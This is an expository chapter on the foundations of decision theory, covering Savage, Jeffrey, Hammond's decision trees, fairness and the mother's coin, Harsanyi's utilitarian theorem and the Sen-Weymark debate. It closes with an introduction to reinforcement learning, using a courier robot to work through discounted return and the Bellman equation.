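Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities, but most real choices do not. Leonard Savage, a statistician, extended the theory to these choices in 1954. He distinguished *states* of the world, which the agent is unsure about and cannot control, from *consequences*, which she cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, is the function that assigns "very comfortable stroll" to dry weather and "miserable wet stroll" to rain. Savage proved that if her preferences among such acts satisfy his axioms, they determine both her utilities and the probabilities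 she gives to the states.

Savage defines an act by the consequence it has in each state. If telling a lie and keeping quiet would have the same consequence in every state, then in his theory they are the same act, and nobody could prefer one to the other. Someone who cares about lying as such has to include "I lied" in the consequence.

Savage's theory requires consequences to be described in detail. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not specific enough, and the consequence should be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also assumed that the agent has preferences among all acts, meaning *all* functions from states to consequences. One of these acts results in "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold, which is impossible. Adding detail to the consequences increases the number of impossible acts she has to rank.

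Richard Jeffrey's theory, from 1965, avoids this problem because it does not separate acts from consequences. His agent ranks propositions, and "I tell a lie" is a proposition just like "it rains". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. The agent can therefore find lying undesirable without first identifying something bad that the lie brings about. Expected utility theory does not have to treat acts as mere routes to consequences, as Savage's version does.

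### Hammond's decision trees

Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes the opening of a 1988 paper by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond called it "an almost unquestioned hypothesis" of modern decision theory that "acts are valued by their consequences". He thought that decision theorists who took this hypothesis seriously for choices made in several stages would have to accept independence too.

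He represented such choices as decision trees. At some branching points the agent chooses, at others chance decides, and each path ends in a consequence. A *behaviour norm* recommends at least one option at every point where she has a choice. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, makes three assumptions about the norm:

- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every logically possible finite tree.
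- Consistency: at each point, the norm recommends the same options whether we consider the whole tree or only the part that still lies ahead.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences available with the same probabilities, the norm's recommendations lead to the same results in both. The shape of the tree does not matter.

To see how independence follows, take someone who prefers C to D in Allais's example.

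1. At first she makes a single choice between C and D before drawing a ticket, and she chooses C.
2. Now we split the problem into two stages. She draws a ticket and we tell her whether it is one of tickets 35–100. If it is, she gets nothing. If not, she chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33/34 chance of $2,500 and a 1/34 chance of nothing. Planning to gamble gives her the same prospects as C, and planning to take the money gives her the same prospects as D. By consequentialism, she must gamble.
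3. We change the first stage so that tickets 35–100 pay $2,400. If she draws one of the other tickets, her second choice is exactly the same as before, so by consistency she must gamble again.
4. Gambling in this new tree gives her the same prospects as A, and taking the money gives her the same prospects as B. If we turn the tree back into a single choice before the draw, consequentialism requires her to choose A.

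So anyone who prefers C to D must also prefer A to B. The argument works for other probabilities and prizes, and its general form yields the independence axiom.

The same assumptions rule out circular preferences, such as *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, much as Brown's conditions did. If someone can either take *x* or go on to choose between *y* and *z*, she will not end up with *z*, because she would choose *y* instead. Rearranging the decision tree lets us rule out *x* and *y* too, so none of the three can be the recommended outcome.

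Completeness is easier to derive, since the norm always has to recommend something. This makes it a weak result about the agent's state of mind, because someone who finds two options impossible to compare and picks one arbitrarily behaves just like someone who finds them equally good (discussion under Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*).

Hammond's three assumptions are not quite enough to guarantee expected-utility maximisation. Someone might always maximise the chance of one particular outcome and consider the chance of a second outcome only to break ties. She would satisfy all three assumptions, but no utilities could represent her preferences. Hammond adds a continuity axiom to rule out such preferences.

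### How this differs from the moral doctrine

Hammond's consequentialism requires choices in different decision trees to be consistent with one another. It does not specify which consequences are good or imply that good consequences make acts right. A malicious man who wants his rival to lose her job can satisfy it, and so can a woman who never lies, provided that her own lies count among the consequences.

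Hammond did want to apply the condition to ethics, and he replied to moral critics of consequentialism, including Anscombe, Williams and Sen. Sen had argued that we should describe consequences broadly enough to include violations of rights, but that even then a gap could remain between evaluating consequences and making a moral judgement that is sensitive to them. Hammond answered that we can close any such gap by including more in the consequences. He admitted that this can make consequentialism a tautology. He thought the useful debate was about what to include, since the doctrine has meaning only once we specify the consequences.

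This concession also weakens his argument for independence. Someone with Allais's preferences could say that "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" is a worse consequence than plain "nothing". Gambling at the second stage of the tree risks the worse consequence, while choosing C at the start risks only plain "nothing". The two trees therefore no longer offer the same prospects, and the argument fails at its second step.

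Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recalls that Savage reported having Allais's preferences himself, and then realised that they violated independence. Savage compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to order it with a radio, for $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. If the man already owned the car, he would not pay $93.85 for a radio. He realises that the way the offer was presented led him to pay more than the radio was worth to him. This is a good reason to be suspicious of Allais's preferences, at least for someone who cares only about money, but it does not show that a person can never have a good reason to care how she reached an outcome.

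### The mother's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave an example in which there does seem to be such a reason. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) retells it as a story about a mother who has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she cannot divide. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright, because that is fairer.

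If the treat has a utility of 1 whichever child receives it, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so she should be indifferent between tossing the coin and simply giving the treat to either child. Her strict preference for the coin violates independence, which implies that swapping two outcomes she finds equally good should make no difference to a lottery. Replacing "Abigail gets it" with "Benjamin gets it" in the coin toss means Benjamin gets the treat for certain, which she likes less.

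Now suppose the coin lands in Abigail's favour. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If we consider only what can still happen, her choice is the same as it was at the start, so consistency requires her to do as he asks. The same reasoning would require her to toss again after every result, and nobody would ever get the treat. Most parents would refuse and tell Benjamin that he has had his chance.

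Machina thought the mother's answer was reasonable. He argued that when an agent's preferences violate independence, we should not assume that she evaluates her remaining options as if the rest of the tree had never existed. The risks she has already run may still matter to her. The mother does not owe Benjamin another toss because the first one gave him a chance of the treat.

Machina called the assumption he rejected "consequentialism", and many decision theorists have adopted his usage. That assumption is much closer to what Hammond called consistency. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson define consequentialism as the principle that a choice depends only on what could happen later. They call "reduction" the principle that an agent should rank plans in a tree as she would rank the same prospects in a single choice. Hammond's argument needs both principles,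 so a critic can resist it by rejecting either.

In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), Edward McClennen separates the assumptions further. He argues that Hammond's framework is closely related to four conditions. Under these conditions, the agent judges a plan by its prospects, reaches the same result whether she chooses a whole plan at the start or works through the tree, carries out the plans she makes, and chooses at each later point as she would if the tree began there. McClennen gives up the last condition. His *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and carries it out, even if she would choose differently at a later point had she arrived there without a plan. The mother can therefore decide to follow the result of the first toss and then do so, violating independence without ever abandoning a plan.

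Bradley and Stefánsson contrast resolute choosers with two other types. A *myopic* agent does whatever seems best at each moment, so she may abandon her plans. A *sophisticated* agent foresees what she will want later and adopts only plans she will be willing to carry out. They report that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication. On this view, resolute choice is puzzling because it seems to involve doing something you no longer prefer merely because you once planned to.

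The mother, though, still has a reason to follow the plan. If she tosses again whenever Abigail wins the first toss, Benjamin's overall chance of the treat is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 and Abigail's is 1/4, which undoes the fairness of the first toss.

Bradley and Stefánsson give a harder case, which we can adapt by adding a third child, Clara. The mother can give Clara the whole treat, or toss a coin between Abigail and Benjamin and give the winner slightly less than the whole treat. She prefers to toss because this spreads the chances more evenly. But once the coin has landed, giving Clara the whole treat would waste less. If the mother cared only about waste at that point, she would abandon her plan. A sophisticated mother would foresee this and give Clara the treat at the start.

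Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, because people often use coins to treat each other fairly. They argue that a chance of the treat can itself benefit a child, even one who loses, and that the mother would destroy this benefit if she ignored the result. She therefore has a reason to keep to her plan after the toss. Whether she is still a consequentialist depends on how we describe the consequences. If they include only who gets how much of the treat, she is not, because she is responding to a chance she gave the children earlier. If they also include the chances, she formally satisfies the principle, though perhaps not the philosophical idea behind it.

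### What we may write into an outcome

If we write fairness into the outcomes, the mother can also satisfy independence. Suppose the treat has a utility of 1 if she just hands it to a child, and 1.2 if the child wins it in a fair toss. Tossing the coin then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, which is higher than 1. Independence no longer requires her to be indifferent, because the toss is not a lottery between the two outcomes in which she hands the treat over. Her answer to Benjamin also makes sense, because if she tosses again after Abigail has won, whoever gets the treat will get it unfairly, which we can give a utility of, say, 0.9.

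The danger is that redescribing outcomes can make any preferences consistent. Suppose Rosa prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. The standard objection is that someone could exploit these preferences. If she has an apple, she will pay a little to exchange it for a cherry, a little more to exchange the cherry for a banana, and more again to get her apple back. But she could claim that "an apple when I could have had a banana" and "an apple when I could have had a cherry" are different outcomes, and then her preferences are no longer circular. If we always allow this, neither transitivity nor independence rules out any pattern of choices.

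In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care whether a child received a treat fairly, so the mother may distinguish her outcomes. Rosa may not distinguish hers unless she can give some reason why turning down a banana makes an apple better or worse. The rule keeps the axioms from becoming empty, but only by relying on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Decision theorists often say that they take people's preferences as given and test them only for consistency. If Broome is right, they cannot do this test until they have decided what it is rational to care about.

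In *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, Verbeek (2001) objects to redescription for a different reason. He regards two principles as central to consequentialism: considerations irrelevant to an agent's values should not determine her choices, and she should look only forwards. Verbeek argues that the mother's preferences violate one or the other, and that a consequentialist cannot avoid this by adding "fairly" to the description of the outcomes. To say that Abigail received the treat fairly is partly to say how she came to get it.

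He thinks the two principles are unacceptable as requirements of rationality because they would stop people from taking fairness, guilt, disappointment or regret into account when they decide what to do. He therefore does not conclude that the mother is irrational.

Verbeek's argument depends on defining consequences narrowly, as things that come after a choice. Someone who adopts Pettit's broader definition, which includes everything we bring about by acting, can count a fair allocation as a consequence of tossing the coin. But they cannot also use Hammond's trees to show that the past is irrelevant, because their outcomes now include facts about the past.

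Redescription also worsens the difficulty with Savage's theory. If "Abigail wins a fair toss" is a consequence, then the mother must have preferences about an act that has this consequence even when the coin lands in Benjamin's favour. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson, 2015) avoids this by extending Jeffrey's theory rather than Savage's. The value of an outcome can then depend on what might have happened, so it can matter to the mother that Benjamin could have won.

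A player in a game may also care about what would have happened. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, imagines that you are arguing with a friend, Barbara, and have decided to leave the room. You want to slam the door if you think she would have shouted at you had you stayed, and to leave calmly if you think she would not have. If consequences include only what people actually do, you are not a consequentialist, because you also care about what Barbara would have done. Perea follows Hammond in letting consequences include whatever the player cares about, which makes you a consequentialist.

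He then asks whether someone who cares only about consequences must have a utility for each of them, as game theorists assume when they write numbers at the ends of a game tree. He calls a player a *preference-based* consequentialist if her ranking of two strategies depends only on how likely each strategy makes each consequence, given her beliefs about the other players. She is a *utility-based* consequentialist if a single utility function over consequences governs all her rankings.

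Every utility-based consequentialist is also a preference-based one, but Perea constructs a three-player game showing that the reverse is not always true. One player cannot fully observe the earlier moves, and her strengths of preference do not add up as utilities would. If three outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, for example, the gap between the best and the worst must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, 0.2 and 0.8. Preference-based consequentialism guarantees that the gaps add up this way only when we compare two strategies at a time.

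Perea proves that the two definitions coincide if the player has only two strategies, if everyone observes all past moves, or if there are only two players and neither forgets what they did or knew. In the proof, only what people actually do counts as a consequence. Perea also assumes that the player's preferences have an expected-utility representation, and that no strategy of hers is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some. So in many ordinary games it is harmless to write utilities at the ends of the tree. But even in decision theory, caring only about consequences does not by itself mean maximising a utility function over them. Hammond could derive a utility function because his norm has to cover every possible tree, whereas Perea's player has only the strategies of a single game.

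### Whether decision theory is biased towards consequentialism

In *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998), the moral and political philosopher Jean Hampton considers the evidence that people regularly violate the axioms of expected utility theory, often in ways that seem reasonable. She argues that the theory fails as an account of how we should reason about means and ends because it is "too consequentialist" in structure.

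The mother's coin supports Hampton if the only outcomes are that Abigail gets the treat and that Benjamin does. But the axioms let us describe outcomes in more detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an outcome can include the act itself, who performs it and why. Its utility need only represent how strong the reasons are for choosing it, and those reasons can come from a promise as well as from anyone's welfare. Consequentialists can also reject expected utility theory, for example because they want to avoid risk more than the independence axiom allows.

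In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010), Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of the main rivals to consequentialism, but that other versions fit less easily. In their view, decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist, but it is not necessarily neutral between moral theories either.

Absolute prohibitions are among the hardest moral rules to fit into expected-utility theory. Suppose a judge believes that punishing an innocent person is so wrong that no benefit could justify it. Every conviction carries some risk of doing so, and the continuity axiom implies that a small enough risk is worth taking for a real benefit. If the judge rejects continuity and treats punishing the innocent as infinitely bad, she can never convict anyone.

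The judge might instead set a threshold and convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is below 5 per cent. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that thresholds cause trouble when we combine decisions. If two unrelated defendants each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, she may convict either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, so it seems she must not convict both. *What Would Lewis Do?* reports that some philosophers think uncertainty of this kind is a very serious problem for non-consequentialists, while Colyvan and his colleagues are more optimistic. The judge could say that she is forbidden only to punish people she *knows* are innocent. This avoids the problem, but she then needs another principle to determine how much risk of a mistaken conviction is acceptable.

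Expected utility theory also makes it hard to accommodate acts that go beyond the call of duty. If an agent ought to choose an option with the highest expected utility, then a permissible heroic act is either required, because it alone has the highest expected utility, or no better than some easier option. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that heroic acts can be better than what duty requires, including satisficing consequentialists. The theory favours maximising, which consequentialism does not require.

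In other cases, a utility function may match a moral theory on every choice. Colyvan, Cox and Steele still ask whether a decision model omits or poorly represents what motivates people who hold non-consequentialist views. We gave the mother's outcomes an extra 0.2 for fairness because matching her preference required it. But she may have tossed the coin simply because both children had an equal claim to the treat, without comparing the value of any outcomes.

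## Harsanyi's argument from expected utility to a sum of utilities

Expected utility theory deals with one chooser at a time, but in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used it to argue for a view very close to utilitarianism. He proved that if everyone's preferences and a moral ranking of the options all obey the axioms, and the moral ranking places two options equally whenever everyone is indifferent between them, then it must rank options by adding up people's utilities.

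Utilitarians needed an argument for summing utilities. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham tells his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies for each person, but never explains why they should add them rather than combine them in some other way. Mill says little more than that each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to everyone together.

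### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose that several people have preferences among lotteries, and that a social observer ranks the same lotteries morally. Everyone's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and so does the observer's ranking. Whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the observer is indifferent too, a condition economists call *Pareto indifference*. Harsanyi's theorem says that the observer's utility U is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

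U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the result with an example about two people and some fruit. We can adapt its argument to an executor dividing an estate between Ann and Ben. Each can get a car, a bicycle or nothing, and prefers them in that order. On a scale where the car has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the bicycle has utility 0.6 for Ann and 0.8 for Ben.

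The executor is the social observer. On her scale, giving Ann and Ben a car each has utility 1, and giving them both nothing has utility 0. Let *p* be her utility for giving a car only to Ann, and *q* her utility for giving a car only to Ben. We want to find *x*, her utility for giving each of them a bicycle.

1. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get bicycles or both get nothing. In another, it decides which of them gets a bicycle while the other gets nothing. Ann has an even chance of a bicycle in both lotteries, and so does Ben. Both are indifferent, so the executor must be too.
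2. Giving a bicycle to Ann alone is as good, in Ann's eyes, as giving her a 60 per cent chance of a car. Ben gets nothing in either case. The executor must again be indifferent, so a bicycle for Ann alone is worth 0.6*p* to her. By the same reasoning, a bicycle for Ben alone is worth 0.8*q*.
3. The first lottery in step 1 has an expected utility of 0.5*x* for the executor, and the second has 0.5 × 0.6*p* + 0.5 × 0.8*q*. These are equal, so *x* = 0.6*p* + 0.8*q*.

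The executor's utility for the two bicycles is therefore *p* times Ann's utility plus *q* times Ben's. Repeating the argument with cars shows that *p* + *q* = 1. An executor who thinks it equally good to give a single car to either of them has weights of 0.5 and values the bicycles at 0.7. If she thinks it three times as good to give the car to Ben, her weights are 0.25 for Ann and 0.75 for Ben, and she values the bicycles at 0.75.

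Expected utility adds up the values of different possibilities. Step 1 lets the executor treat an outcome in which two people both get something the same way as a gamble over which of them gets it, so the values for different people can be added up too.

The proof assumes that she can combine any result for Ann with any result for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades before he stated it. Others have proved the theorem without it, but then the weights may not be unique.

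### Equality and disagreement

Someone who cares about equality can object to step 1 by rejecting Pareto indifference. In the first lottery, Ann and Ben are sure to end up with the same thing, while in the second, one of them is sure to lose out. An egalitarian executor might therefore prefer the first lottery, although neither Ann nor Ben prefers it. The mother who preferred tossing a coin to handing over the treat denied a different premise, that the social ranking should satisfy independence.

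People must also agree about probabilities, which Harsanyi assumed in his proof to be objective and known to everyone. Suppose that Ann is 90 per cent sure it will rain tomorrow and Ben is 90 per cent sure it won't. The executor could give the one remaining car to Ann if it rains and to Ben if it stays dry. Each is 90 per cent sure of getting it under this plan, so both prefer it to tossing a coin. But exactly one of them will get the car either way. If the executor considers those two results equally good, she has no reason to prefer the bet on the weather, even though Ann and Ben both do.

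Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, states the general result that if individual and social preferences all satisfy the axioms, and the social ranking follows people's unanimous preferences, then everyone must assign the same probability to every event. One way to avoid this conclusion is for the observer to respect people's preferences about final results but not their preferences about gambles, which depend partly on beliefs that may be wrong. The observer's ranking then need not be a sum of utilities. But almost any result is itself a gamble. A swim with friends, for example, could lead to cramp, and the cramp to drowning. Broome considers this objection strong but not conclusive, because a complete description of a possible world might count as a final result.

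Several recent works examine how much of the theorem still holds when its conditions fail. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the observer departs only slightly from the Pareto condition, her utility is still close to a weighted sum. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) deals with people who cannot rank every pair of options, so each person's preferences are represented by a set of utility functions instead of one. It characterises ways of combining these sets that respect forms of unanimity missing from earlier rules. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* extends Harsanyi's approach beyond the standard axioms.

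### Weights and comparisons between people

Pareto indifference does not guarantee that the weights are positive. An executor who detested Ben could give his utility a negative weight and still be indifferent whenever Ann and Ben both were. Ruling out such an executor takes a stronger condition, that the observer must prefer the first of two lotteries if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the second. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) state in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that positive weights then exist, though other weights may also work. For example, if Cal's utility always equalled the sum of Ann's and Ben's, weights of 1, 1 and 1 for Ann, Ben and Cal would always give the same total as weights of 3, 3 and −1.

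Equal weights are harder to obtain, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, the executor's ranking stays the same. We can therefore make the weights equal by choosing suitable units, but this does not mean that the executor treats Ann and Ben equally. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), which extends the approach to people whose choices vary at random, notes that the theorem could not guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities had some meaning of its own.

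One way to supply that meaning is to compare how well off different people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Suppose that Ann at level 9 and Ben at level 4 is as good as Ann at 4 and Ben at 9. Since moral value is a sum of utilities,

u_Ann(9) + u_Ben(4) = u_Ann(4) + u_Ben(9)

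and so u_Ann(9) − u_Ann(4) = u_Ben(9) − u_Ben(4). Moving from level 4 to level 9 counts for the same whichever of them does it. We can therefore use one utility function for everybody, but only if it makes sense to say that Ann and Ben are at the same level.

Harsanyi's earlier argument, from 1953, also requires comparisons between people. He asked what a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer if she had an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes and circumstances. Her expected utility is then the average of the utilities she assigns to being each person. But to calculate it, she has to decide how being Ann with a car compares with being Ben with a car, and she can't work that out from Ann's preferences about cars and bicycles.

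Philosophers disagree about whether the 1955 theorem assumes such comparisons or provides them. Broome held that it assumes they are possible. Nebel adds that, on Broome's view, its conclusion also tells us how to make them. On this view, when the executor judges that a car for Ben counts for more than a car for Ann, she also fixes a common measure of their good. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Nebel argues that the theorem neither assumes nor implies comparisons between people, and they agree. The proof supports this view, since *p* and *q* are the executor's own utilities for different outcomes. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act *as if* she compared people's utilities, even without enough information to do so objectively, just as she must act as if she assigned probabilities to uncertain events.

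### The Sen-Weymark objection

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote his verdict that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity". Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, while the theorem adds up numbers that represent people's preferences among lotteries. The axioms don't imply that these numbers measure welfare. The difference is easy to miss because, as *Lessons from economics* points out, economists call both welfare and these numbers "utility".

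The example of Ann's cottage shows that maximising a sum of utilities can differ from maximising total welfare. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal each have a utility equal to the square root of their welfare, and that an observer maximises the expected sum of the three utilities. All of Harsanyi's conditions hold, and the weights are equal and positive. The utilities add up to 6 if Ann gives Ben the cottage (option X) and to 7 if she shares it (option Y). The observer therefore chooses Y, although total welfare is 26 under X and only 17 under Y. The observer is a prioritarian, and this view is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem.

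The square root also describes these people's attitude to risk. Ben would rather have 9 units of welfare for certain than an even chance of 25 or nothing, even though the gamble offers 12.5 units on average. The certain option has a utility of 3, while the gamble has an expected utility of 2.5. If his utility were linear in his welfare, he would take the gamble, and the observer would choose X. In *General and Personal Good*, Broome describes how the theorem connects prioritarianism with avoiding risk, and utilitarianism with being neutral about it. This result is substantial even if Sen is right, because anyone who accepts the premises cannot settle the questions of risk and equality separately.

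In 1991 the economist John Weymark developed Sen's objection by pointing out that we use expected utilities for convenience and could represent the same preferences with other numbers. We can describe the observer as adding up the square roots of Ann, Ben and Cal's welfare figures or as adding up their utilities, and her choices are the same either way. So we can't learn anything about her ethics from the fact that we can write her ranking as a plain sum.

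### Replies to the objection

Harsanyi thought Sen's disagreement with him was about words. As he saw it, Sen would have us maximise a weighted sum of utilities, as utilitarians do, while refusing to call those utilities measures of welfare. He called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen had already imagined a critic objecting that he could not relate Sen's welfare numbers to anyone's observed behaviour. Sen answered that Harsanyi could not do this for his own comparisons between people either, and that both of them were relying on introspection.

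In reply, Broome first applies the axioms to how good a lottery is *for* a person, rather than to her preferences. The man who wants to drink acid because he thinks it is beer is then no longer a problem, since drinking it is bad for him. But the utilities still might not measure *how much* better one outcome is than another. For that we need what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one lottery is at least as good for someone as another if and only if it gives her at least as much expected welfare. If this is true, utility rises linearly with welfare, and adding utilities amounts to adding welfare.

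The hypothesis looks implausible at first because it implies that someone with 10 units of welfare would be better off with an even chance of 21 units or nothing, which is worth 10.5 on average. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given impartiality, everyone must have the same utility function, so a single attitude to risk must be right for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. But a critic could equally treat this uniformity as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

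Another of Broome's defences is that we may have no separate measure of welfare that could differ from utility. He doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another. Greaves makes a similar point by comparing welfare to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a narrower door. But "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. She thinks that "welfare" was vague in the same way before decision theory, and that Harsanyi made it precise by using expected utility to set the scale.

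On this view, someone who says that Ben gets 25 units from the cottage has to explain what the 25 stands for. If the numbers get their meaning only from his attitude to gambles, his welfare is the same as his utility, which is 5 in X and 3 in Y. Sharing the cottage then produces the most welfare, and the observer we called a prioritarian turns out to be a utilitarian. She chooses Y either way. Someone who prefers X can still disagree with her by saying that Ben's gain matters more than Ben's attitude to gambles suggests.

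Sen's objection is stronger if welfare has a scale that does not depend on gambles. A hedonist might count the smallest noticeable steps of pleasure, as Edgeworth proposed, but Greaves sees no particular reason to expect such steps to match how much the changes matter. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, but this assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. They also sometimes ask how many people we would have to help in one way to do as much good as helping one person in another. This assumes that we should add up welfare across people, which is what Harsanyi was trying to prove.

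In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) later conceded that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still thought their proposal fell short as a normative argument.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen while accepting that welfare has its own scale. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes without risk by total welfare, and assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. Total welfare and a weighted sum of utilities then both represent her ranking of riskless outcomes. If people's circumstances vary enough, the two sums can rank all these outcomes the same way only if each person's utility rises in a straight line with their welfare. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then maximise a weighted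 sum of welfare. The weights may still be unequal, which they admit is a weakness from a utilitarian's point of view.

Harsanyi's conclusion depends mainly on the assumption about lotteries. Suppose again that utility is the square root of welfare, and that Ann, Ben and Cal can each have either 6.25 units for certain or an even chance of 25 or nothing. All three are indifferent, since both options have an expected utility of 2.5. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare will want them all to gamble, because that yields 12.5 units each on average. She therefore violates Pareto indifference, and no other way of extending her ranking to lotteries would satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would defend giving up those conditions, but someone who thinks that caution reduces people's welfare has an obvious motive for doing so. Greaves objects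 from the other side that the extra mathematics has no clear meaning unless there is an independent scale of welfare for it to describe.

### Hammond's welfare functions

Hammond derived a sum of utilities by extending the decision trees from which he had derived independence. He let each consequence describe what happens to every member of society, and added two assumptions. The first is that only each person's own chances matter, not whether people's fortunes rise and fall together. The executor relied on this assumption in step 1. The second is that when a decision affects only one person, society should do whatever is right for that person, however everyone else is faring. If two lotteries are equally good for each person, we can get from one to the other by changing one person's prospects at a time, and no step makes the lottery better or worse for society. This gives Pareto indifference,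 and the sum then follows by Harsanyi's theorem.

Hammond calls the functions in his sum "individual welfare functions", but warns that they need not be connected to happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. They represent the right decisions in cases that affect only one person. If it would be right to send Ben to school against his will, and his schooling affected nobody else, school gives him more "welfare" in this sense, even if he is miserable there and never benefits. Zero is the level above which it is right to bring someone into existence, other things being equal, so a person who is glad to be alive could have negative welfare.

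Hammond's theory also changes the meaning of welfare comparisons between people. Saying that one person's welfare is higher than another's means that society does better by creating the first person than the second. Hammond accepts that the theory is an "empty shell" until someone supplies ethical judgements about which consequences matter. The theory has the form of utilitarianism, but those judgements could come from almost any view of what is good for people.

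### From one agent to everyone

In a society with only one member, Harsanyi's theorem would imply only that the social ranking matches that person's own. It becomes interesting when other people's preferences count too, and expected utility theory does not require anyone to count them. Ann can satisfy every axiom as an egoist and keep the cottage for herself. To make her a utilitarian, we would have to persuade her to rank outcomes on everyone's behalf, to follow the others' preferences as well as her own, and to give all three people equal weight. Even then, if utility is the square root of welfare, she would share the cottage unless we also convinced her that a unit of welfare matters just as much to someone who already has plenty.

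## How reinforcement learning maximises reward, and which moral claims that matches

Like Harsanyi's observer, a reinforcement learning program maximises a sum, but it adds up rewards over time rather than utilities across people. The method does not specify what the rewards measure.

### States, rewards and the return

Researchers usually describe the program's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the program, or agent, observes a state *s* and takes an action *a*. Its environment responds with a reward *r* and a new state *s′*. The probability of each response, written p(s′, r | s, a), depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, treats this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a robot's battery drains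 faster after a fall, for example, the state must record whether it has fallen.

Suppose a courier robot is standing at a junction with a parcel. It can take a short route across a private garden or a long one by road. It earns 10 when it delivers the parcel, which happens at step 1 if it crosses the garden and at step 3 if it goes by road. All other rewards are zero. Its return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

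where γ is the *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the long one 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A robot that maximises its return will cross the garden.

Now the designers add a penalty of 3 for trespass, which the robot incurs at step 0 when it enters the garden. The short route is now worth −3 + 9 = 6 and the long one is still worth 7.29, so the robot does better to go by road. Any penalty above 1.71 would make the long route better.

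### The Bellman equation

The *value* of a state is the return the robot can expect from that state onwards. It depends on what the robot does next, so each policy has its own *value function*, which assigns a value to every state. The best policy has the highest value in every state, and its value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)]

The sum covers every next state and reward that might follow an action, each weighted by its probability. A state's value is the expected reward from the best available action plus the expected discounted value of the next state.

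We can solve the equation for the courier by working backwards. The state at the end of the road, one action away from delivery, is worth 10. The state one step earlier is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the one before that 8.1, so setting off by road from the junction is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The garden is also one action away from delivery, so it is worth 10 too, and entering it from the junction is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. The junction is worth the larger of these two values, 7.29. Once the robot has the right values, it only has to compare the results of each possible next action, because the values already take account of everything that could follow.

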